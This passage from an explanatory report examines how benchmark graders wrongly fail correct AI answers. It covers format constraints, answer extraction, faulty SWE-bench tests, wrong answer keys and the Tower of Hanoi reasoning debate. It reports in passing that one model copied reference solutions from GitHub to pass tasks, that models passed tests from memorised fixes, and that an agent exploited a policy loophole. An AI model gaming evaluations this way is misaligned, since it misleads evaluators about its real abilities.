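Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's tests but nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, mostly because the test conditions differed. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit the limit on 49% of its JSON answers. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, its score rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free reasoning. Lee and colleagues also used a simpler schema, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and Haiku lost nothing under a similarly light schema in Fan's tests. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never hit the limit and gained only two points from the larger one, so the long schema seems to have made its reasoning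 worse.

A model's ordinary score is a poor guide to how much capacity it has to spare. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same when reasoning freely, but on problems that both solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Even Sonnet may be affected by the required format. When Fan later reran it with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic served the model, though Sonnet's results in the other conditions stayed stable. On 133 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant.

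GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a tool call, compared with 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the long schema. When forced, it wrote only the tool's arguments, with no reasoning. A harness that forces a tool call on every turn could similarly lower the score of any agent that has no separate phase for thinking.

The remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to format its answer. Lee and colleagues had their open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second turn, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. When Fan had Haiku reason first and write the JSON afterwards, its score rose from 54% to 82%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in a single pass, with the decoder applying no format constraints until the model writes a trigger token. By Firestone's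 test of removing the suspected obstacle, these gains are good evidence that the models could already do the mathematics.

### String matching and pattern extraction

The oldest way to grade an answer is exact match, which compares the text with an answer key, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. It suits short answers with one obvious wording, but models that answer in sentences score badly. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people re-mark answers to a sample of questions that Google users had asked. Re-marking raised the score of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by nearly 60 points in the test where the model was given no example answers. More than half of the exact-match failures were answers that meant the same as the key.

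This fault is well known from trivia questions, but it can also distort an experiment on how formatting affects reasoning. Lee and colleagues first marked the mathematics answers with a rule-based scorer that could recognise equivalent expressions. It still rejected "10%" when the key said 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the key said "3,5,7". When a model replaced the scorer as judge, it reversed a rejection for 3.3% of all free-text responses but for 10.5% of those in Markdown, so the scorer's false negative rate depended on the format. Changing the grader cut the measured loss from formatting on these problems from 10.1 to 6.6 points, which means about a third of the apparent damage to the models' reasoning came from the scorer's errors.

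For longer responses, evaluators often use pattern extraction, in which a program searches for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes whatever follows. Kurt scored the same recorded Llama answers from the last-letter experiment in three ways. Llama scored 35% with a strict pattern that expected four letters in a row, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to read the answers, and 61% with a handful of looser patterns. The answers recovered by the looser patterns typically had hyphens, spaces or quotation marks between or around the right letters. Kurt wrote these patterns after looking at the missed answers, so they would probably do less well on another model's output.

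### Scoring by the probability of each option

Evaluators can score multiple-choice tests without reading the model's output. The harness computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. This method takes little compute, needs no parsing and works on base models that produce rambling output. But it assumes that the probability of an option's text measures how likely the model rates that option to be correct.

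That assumption fails when an idea has several names. Suppose the question is what a family sits on to watch television, and the options include "settee" and "stool". Left to answer freely, the model would give these probabilities:

| Possible answer | Probability | On the list of options? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sofa | 50% | no |
| couch | 30% | no |
| stool | 6% | yes |
| settee | 4% | yes |

If a model puts 84% of its probability on words for the right piece of furniture, but only 4% on "settee", the word listed as an option, and 6% on "stool", the harness compares 4% with 6% and records "stool". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They propose dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, so that the score reflects how much the question raised that option's probability. If the neutral prompt gives "stool"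 3% and "settee" 0.2%, the ratios are 2 for "stool" and 20 for "settee", so "settee" wins.

Comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D avoids competition between synonyms, but requires the model to match each letter to its option. The model also has to choose before writing any reasoning, since the harness scores only the first token after "Answer:".

### Prompt sensitivity

The minor prompt changes that Biderman and colleagues warned about can even change how models rank. In one example, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this instability comes from the models and how much from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with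 scoring by a model judge.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's score under option-probability scoring ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with half a point when a judge read what the model wrote. Using a judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, where the conventional scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96.

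Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. On multiple-choice tests, however, their judge read written answers while the conventional score came from option probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from letting the models write rather than from the judge. Their results on harder questions also show real instability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models was still only 0.50 when the judge did the scoring. When people marked one model's answers under all 12 templates, the marks were the same for every template on 86% of ARC questions but only 52% of GPQA questions. Individual answers can change in both directions while the average score stays steady, so this instability may matter little for a claim about overall accuracy. But a developer who needs the right answer to a particular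 hard question still has reason to try several prompts.

### Free reasoning against easy extraction

Requiring a fixed format lets an evaluator read nearly every answer, but may make the answers worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, and extracted answers from the responses with fixed patterns and with xFinder, a model trained for that task.

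| Questions | How the answer was read | Model reasons first | Model must use a fixed format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All subjects | Fixed patterns | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| All subjects | xFinder | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| Science and mathematics | Fixed patterns | 44.5% | 43.2% |
| Science and mathematics | xFinder | 47.2% | 43.6% |

When fixed patterns extract the answers, reasoning seems to bring no overall benefit. When xFinder extracts them, reasoning raises the score by 2.3 points overall and by 3.6 points in science and mathematics. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses, compared with 0.6% of those in the fixed format, so worse extraction almost exactly offset the gain from better reasoning.

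People then read a sample of 1,000 responses. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between people and fixed patterns was 0.98 for responses in the fixed format but 0.84 for reasoned responses. Kappa between people and the better version of xFinder fell from 0.98 to 0.90, while people agreed with each other almost as well on reasoned responses as on formatted ones.

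xFinder also makes mistakes in the model's favour or at random, mostly on responses that have no clear answer. One response explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "B. Africa". The human readers marked cases like this as having no valid answer. On 1,000 responses edited to contradict themselves in this way, the better version of xFinder noticed 1.9%. With deliberately ambiguous responses it sometimes seemed to solve the question itself. On one science test, when it picked an option that the response hadn't chosen, the option was correct 77% to 90% of the time. That gives the tested model credit for the extractor's knowledge.

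A general-purpose model used as a judge can compare meanings instead of looking for a letter, which is why it recovered so many correct answers in the experiments on formats and prompts. But it also makes errors, and Fiedler found that these may differ between the models being compared. Regrading with a judge is therefore most convincing when people check a sample of its decisions.

### A regrade that reversed a comparison

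*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) shows that grading can change which models score higher, even with recent models. Yang and Hou gave 150 MATH questions to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with thinking turned off and a limit of 2,048 tokens. A rule-based scorer put DeepSeek 7.89 points behind Qwen. Three language models then re-marked suspected false negatives, without knowing which model had written each answer. After Yang and Hou applied only the unanimous corrections, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead.

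The panel saw 70 rejected answers from DeepSeek but only 24 from Qwen. It saw no answers to these questions that the scorer had passed, so it could only raise scores. Yang and Hou therefore warn against attributing the reversal entirely to the grader. However, their counts show that uneven selection cannot explain it alone. Of Qwen's 450 responses, 49 ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so even the most generous grader could have passed no more than 401, or 89.1%. Qwen started at 82.9% and could not go down, so DeepSeek must have ended with at least 89.8%, above Qwen's maximum.

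The panel may still have been too lenient. It graded all 100 control answers correctly, but a mechanical check could settle those, and different models may make the same mistakes on harder ones. The new result also doesn't show that DeepSeek is better at mathematics, because the second comparison mostly penalised Qwen for writing at length. Qwen ran out of tokens without giving an answer in 10.9% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, and that gap of 9.2 points is larger than DeepSeek's lead. The first comparison had mostly penalised DeepSeek for answers the scorer couldn't match.

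### Refusals and "I don't know"

A response can also lack an answer because the model declined to give one. Molfese and colleagues had their human readers record refusals, contradictions and unfinished responses as different kinds of invalid answer. Ordinary accuracy scores all of them as zero, the same as a confident wrong answer.

This rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers on a test with four options per question. One says "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60%. The other guesses and scores 70%, although it knows no more. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would bring both to 60%. In general, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w and an abstention earns 0, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only when

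p > w / (1 + w)

The threshold is 25% when w is 1/3 and 75% when w is 3. The prompt has to state the rule, because how cautious the model should be depends on it. An evaluator who wants to keep a simple metric can report correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

A model that declines to answer a question may be unable to answer it. To check, the evaluator can ask the declined questions again, require a best guess for each, and see whether those guesses beat chance.

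If a model refuses, for safety reasons, to answer most questions in a test of dangerous biology, its low score shows that a direct request doesn't work. The score is weak evidence of what the model knows, and someone might still get that knowledge by rephrasing the questions or training the refusals away. Leaving the refused questions out of the average can also bias the score, because a model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous ones more often. Fan reported dropping 14 pairs of responses from one analysis because of content filters, server errors or missing answers, so readers can see that the number was too small to matter among nearly 5,000 responses.

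### When following the format is part of the task

One objection to lenient grading is that following instructions is itself a capability, so a model that can't produce the requested JSON has failed at something its users may need. Ray's results show that this objection holds when a program has to use the answers. With JSON requested only in the prompt, the small models got 19.7% of answers right, but only 12.0% were both right and in a form that a program could use. A lenient grader would have counted the other 7.7 points as correct, even though a product relying on those answers would have crashed or done nothing. Enforcing the schema gave 11.0% correct answers, all usable, so the two methods produced almost the same share of usable correct answers.

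The objection applies only if the model was told what to do. The prompt that Kurt criticised never mentioned JSON, and an answer key of "864 in²" penalises a model for leaving out a unit that the question may not have requested. Failing an unstated requirement mostly shows that the model didn't guess it. Even when the instructions are clear, a mathematics benchmark score should not include skill at XML without disclosure, because people will read it as a measure of mathematics.

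A format failure also matters less if the people using the model can easily repair it. A company can add a second turn that reformats the answer, and a person seeking help with a cyberattack can read the answer in any layout. But a malformed tool call stops an agent carrying out the attack, at least until someone adds a retry to the harness.

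## Faulty tests, unclear tasks and wrong answer keys

Running code against tests avoids most problems with answer formats, because a test checks what the code does regardless of how the model presents it. But correct solutions fail if a test requires something that isn't in the task description. They also fail when a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. These faults may raise the false negative rate to nearly 100% on the affected tasks while leaving other tasks in the benchmark unaffected.

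### How SWE-bench turns a GitHub issue into a task

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user describes a problem in a post called an issue. A developer later submits a pull request, a proposed change with a fix and tests for it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the developer's fix or the tests.

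OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent has to pass two sets of hidden tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means the agent broke something.

The developer wrote those tests to confirm one specific fix, often after a discussion the agent can't read. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on in the pull request. An agent that just made the setting work would fail.

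### The 2024 review

To find tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many problems had both faults, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. It then picked 500 of the remaining problems to form SWE-bench Verified.

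With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified also has fewer long tasks, which could explain some of the rise, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty. Scores were still higher on Verified, most clearly among the easier tasks, where OpenAI had the most data.

The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o solved the discarded problems. If it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% that were kept, those problems account for 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded 68.3%, which means it solved about 8% of them. The discarded problems were therefore much harder to pass but not all impossible, which fits OpenAI's view that the filter was probably overzealous.

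### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks. The company selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found material faults in 59.4% of these 138 problems.

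In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced one way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for behaviour the description didn't specify. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test works. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase, and the issue asks for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made this change put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name. If an agent reads the type hints correctly but calls its function something else, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests in the file,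 so the agent fails without its diagrams being checked.

OpenAI's example of a wide test is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. The faulty ones number 82, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and every other task was sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. The true limit could be lower, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Their tests evidently accept o3's solutions but may reject other correct ones. The limit could also be higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely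 difficult or impossible, and a model can pass some of those that are possible.

### Passing unfair tests from memory

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on Verified. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. The model could supply the name that the hidden tests needed because its training data covered Django's later history.

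OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, to elicit details they hadn't been given. All three reproduced the developer's fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given only the task's ID. The transcripts show that some of the problems were in the models' training data, but not how many points this added to their scores.

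The benchmark therefore rejected correct solutions that didn't match the developer's choices and gave credit to models that had memorized those choices. The two errors partly cancel in a total score, but they distort comparisons between models. Of two equally skilled models, the one that had seen the Pylint fix in training would be more likely to write a function called `get_annotation`. Contamination lowers the false negative rate in the grader formula only for that model, so a lead of a few points may only reflect its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

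### How many points strict tests cost

OpenAI's engineers had looked only at hard problems. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks in Verified. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models thought some such fix would fail. On held-out labelled tasks, this method caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

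It flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. One of them is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, and its test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0". The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen test requirements that the task descriptions didn't specify. They then regraded 2,186 patches (sets of code changes) that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Counting all of those as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, raising their scores by up to 12 points and changing the rank of 28 of them.

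Looser tests also accept wrong patches. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen one requirement in tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In a sample the researchers read, the patches for four of the five tasks fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 12 points are therefore an upper bound. Claude had also helped to flag the tasks that it later loosened, so the regrading was not an independent check. Even so, the difference between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless the original tests had rejected a good number of correct fixes.

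That casts doubt on the common assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), for example, had project maintainers review patches that passed and counted every patch that failed as rejected.

The results also show why passing an unfair test is not proof of contamination. Four tasks that human reviewers and nearly all the top submissions had treated as fair in fact required an arbitrary choice, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list. The agents usually made the choice that the tests expected. They may have remembered it, but they may also have guessed it or followed the style of the surrounding code.

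The same fault affects the data that developers use to train coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of the same kind. The auditing agents had to support each claim of a faulty test with an alternative fix that the tests rejected, not just an opinion. They concluded that the tests for 1,091 tasks (48%) rejected a correct fix, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed 963 of these. An agent trained on such tasks gets no reward for some of its correct work.

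Adding tests can introduce new faults. A project called SWE-ABS strengthened the tests in Verified to catch wrong patches that had been passing. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the project's developers then found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were tied to details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests before publishing their main results.

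### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each Pro task comes with a list of requirements written by a person, so its tests should less often check for behavior the task didn't specify.

The next day, a LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude's help. It mostly found tests that were too lenient and requirements far more detailed than what the tests checked. But one task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, could be passed only with a wrong solution. Flipt's developers had at first made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix.

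OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after its own audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the same tasks, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that checked too little.

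Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. The best model at the time passed 80.3% of Pro, or 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Either the tests were lenient or the model guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required. Subtracting the broken share from 100% gives a reasonable ceiling on scores for Verified, where the auditors counted faults that make a task harder to pass. The same calculation for Pro would give 66%, which models had already exceeded.

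According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in that result because it has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but a separate screening also favored DeepSWE. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to rate the quality of each task's tests, with the same cutoff for every benchmark. 461 of Pro's 731 tasks passed, compared with 110 of DeepSWE's 113, which suggests that automatic tests can be much better than Pro's.

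Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went on to repair the benchmark. The team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Their counts show which faults were most common:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
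| Faulty grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Task gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Mostly too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The total of 480 is about two thirds of the benchmark and twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from faults in the grading software. Many of the repairs only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests, so the original faults may rarely have changed a result.

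Some did change results. In another Flipt task, a correct solution had to update a settings file that the hidden tests also modified, so the grader couldn't install its tests and recorded a failure. Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 failed a total of 44 runs for this reason. After the team fixed the grader, neither model failed a run this way.

When a task left out a requirement, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions and didn't change the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task concerned Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. When Vuls couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No configuration had solved this task before the repair,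 and all five systems tested solved it afterwards. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any configuration before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. Comparing this with 80.3% doesn't show how much the faults lowered scores, because the models are newer and the team discarded 89 tasks. Clearer instructions also remove some of the work, since professional programmers often have to find out what a vague request means. A model that does well with a complete specification may be worse at that. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the final checks, which required the new text to supply the missing information without revealing the solution.

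Copied solutions may also have inflated the old Pro scores. During the repair work, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks are worth more than 15 points, so internet access may have raised this model's score by as much as the strict tests lowered it.

### Instructions that disagree with the grader

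Tasks written specially for a benchmark can have the same problems as tasks from GitHub. Anthropic describes a fault in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. A task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

Several of the tasks behind METR's time horizons had a subtler fault. They asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. If a task asked for a program with 90% accuracy, for example, an agent that stopped at exactly 90% would fail, but one that kept improving the program would pass. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Because the fault affected models unequally, it could make a less careful model look more capable. Kirgis and colleagues report that the bug led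 METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

Sometimes the grader fails an answer because nobody anticipated it. In τ2-bench, the agent plays a customer service representative who must follow a company's policy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. If the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent can work out what the rules allow, the failure is a false negative. But an airline might consider the failure correct, since it probably wouldn't want its staff looking for loopholes. To settle this, the task would need to specify whether the agent should follow the letter of the policy or its purpose.

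Kirgis and colleagues found such problems in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the earlier τ-Bench. In nine, the expected answer broke the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a date of birth that differed between the database and the answer key. Leaving out these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

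The researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Removing the hardest tasks from any benchmark would raise the average, so the doubling alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty. Stronger evidence is that the researchers found a specific fault in each task on their list. In an independent audit of the same benchmark, Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Language models flagged tasks more readily than the human auditors did. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that the human auditors considered sound, so an evaluator who removed every task it flagged would have discarded almost half of the good ones.

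### Wrong answer keys

Exam-style benchmarks have answer keys instead of tests, and these keys contain errors, especially when the questions are so hard that few people can check them. If the answer is a long number, a wrong key marks every correct answer wrong, and a wrong answer will hardly ever match the key by chance. The best models therefore lose the most points, as they do with any overly strict grader. The main exception is a model that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

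FrontierMath is a set of original math problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem before Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, accepted it. An early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

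Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The error rate was somewhat lower in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) than in the rest (128 of 300, or 43%).

If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the old version. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on a news aggregator, the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This would be expected if the errors affected all the models about equally. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but they made the old version understate how much research mathematics AI could do.

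Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields, has similar problems. Reviewers who rechecked it confirmed only 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and remained uncertain about the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Some of the faults were in the questions themselves, so the share revised (46%) isn't the rate of wrong answers. Because more than a quarter of the questions are still uncertain, a score on the full set can't show whether a model's remaining errors come from gaps in its knowledge or from faults in the answer key.

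## Puzzles whose solutions could not be written out

Some test items are impossible to pass, either because they have no solution or because the solution is longer than the model is allowed to write. Both problems affected an influential paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and reported that their accuracy falls to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. Other researchers replied that the test was at fault, and each side was right about some of the puzzles.

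### The test and its result

The paper used four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase:

- **Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping** has n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space. The two colours swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
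- **River Crossing** has n actors and their n agents, who share a boat with k seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World** asks for stacks of lettered blocks to be rebuilt in a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also ran OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, including their working, and could not run code. The researchers asked each model for the complete list of moves, both in its final answer and for any solution it considered in its working. A program then replayed the list, and one illegal move meant a score of zero.

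On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. These models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size where they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

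### Running out of room

To move the largest disk, the solver has to move all the smaller ones out of the way and later put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. The required format wrote a move as three numbers in brackets, such as [1, 0, 2] for moving disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the final list alone needs:

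| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000 limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not have passed with 13 disks or more. If it followed the instructions and wrote the list of moves in its reasoning as well as in its answer, it would have run out of tokens at 12 disks. The revised version of the paper drops all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

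The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. It argued that the limit also explained the failures at 7 and 8 disks, because the models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. That would take about 5(2^n − 1)² tokens, or 325,125 for 8 disks. But DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens, so the formula must be wrong. The comment also misapplied the formula, which allows only 6 disks at that limit, not 7 or 8. A corrected version of the comment allows about 10 tokens per move, which leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the models failed on smaller puzzles. The comment puts o3-mini's limit at 100,000 tokens, enough for the 13-disk list but not the 14-disk one.

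The Decoder reported that Alex Lawsen, the human author, had meant the comment as a joke. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen recalls learning from a researcher that real conference submissions are often no better. Marcus dismissed the comment as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The comment was a joke and did contain errors, but some of its criticisms were correct.

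The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, made the better argument that the larger puzzles need more reasoning than the models had space for, even where the answer itself would fit. Suppose a model uses 50 tokens per move to keep track of the pegs. With 10 disks, the reasoning and the final list of moves would take 61,380 tokens, which only just fits, and 11 disks would not fit. With 8 disks, however, they would take 15,300 tokens, about a quarter of the limit.

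Shojaee and colleagues also checked where the lists first went wrong. The first illegal move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks. The limit had not cut these answers short.

### Declining to do the work

The position of the first error can't show whether a model lost track while working out the moves or had stopped working them out. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the responses. Chan (2025) reports in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its approach at 9 disks. It wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. A list written that way would contain early mistakes too.

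This would also explain why the models' working was shorter on large puzzles. Apple's researchers saw it as a fundamental limit on reasoning effort, while Chan considers it good judgement, since a person would also rather write a script than a thousand moves by hand. Chan suggests that training encouraged the habit, because models learn by solving mathematics and coding problems, where simulating an algorithm by hand rarely helps. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi to study this kind of behaviour, which it calls context anxiety.

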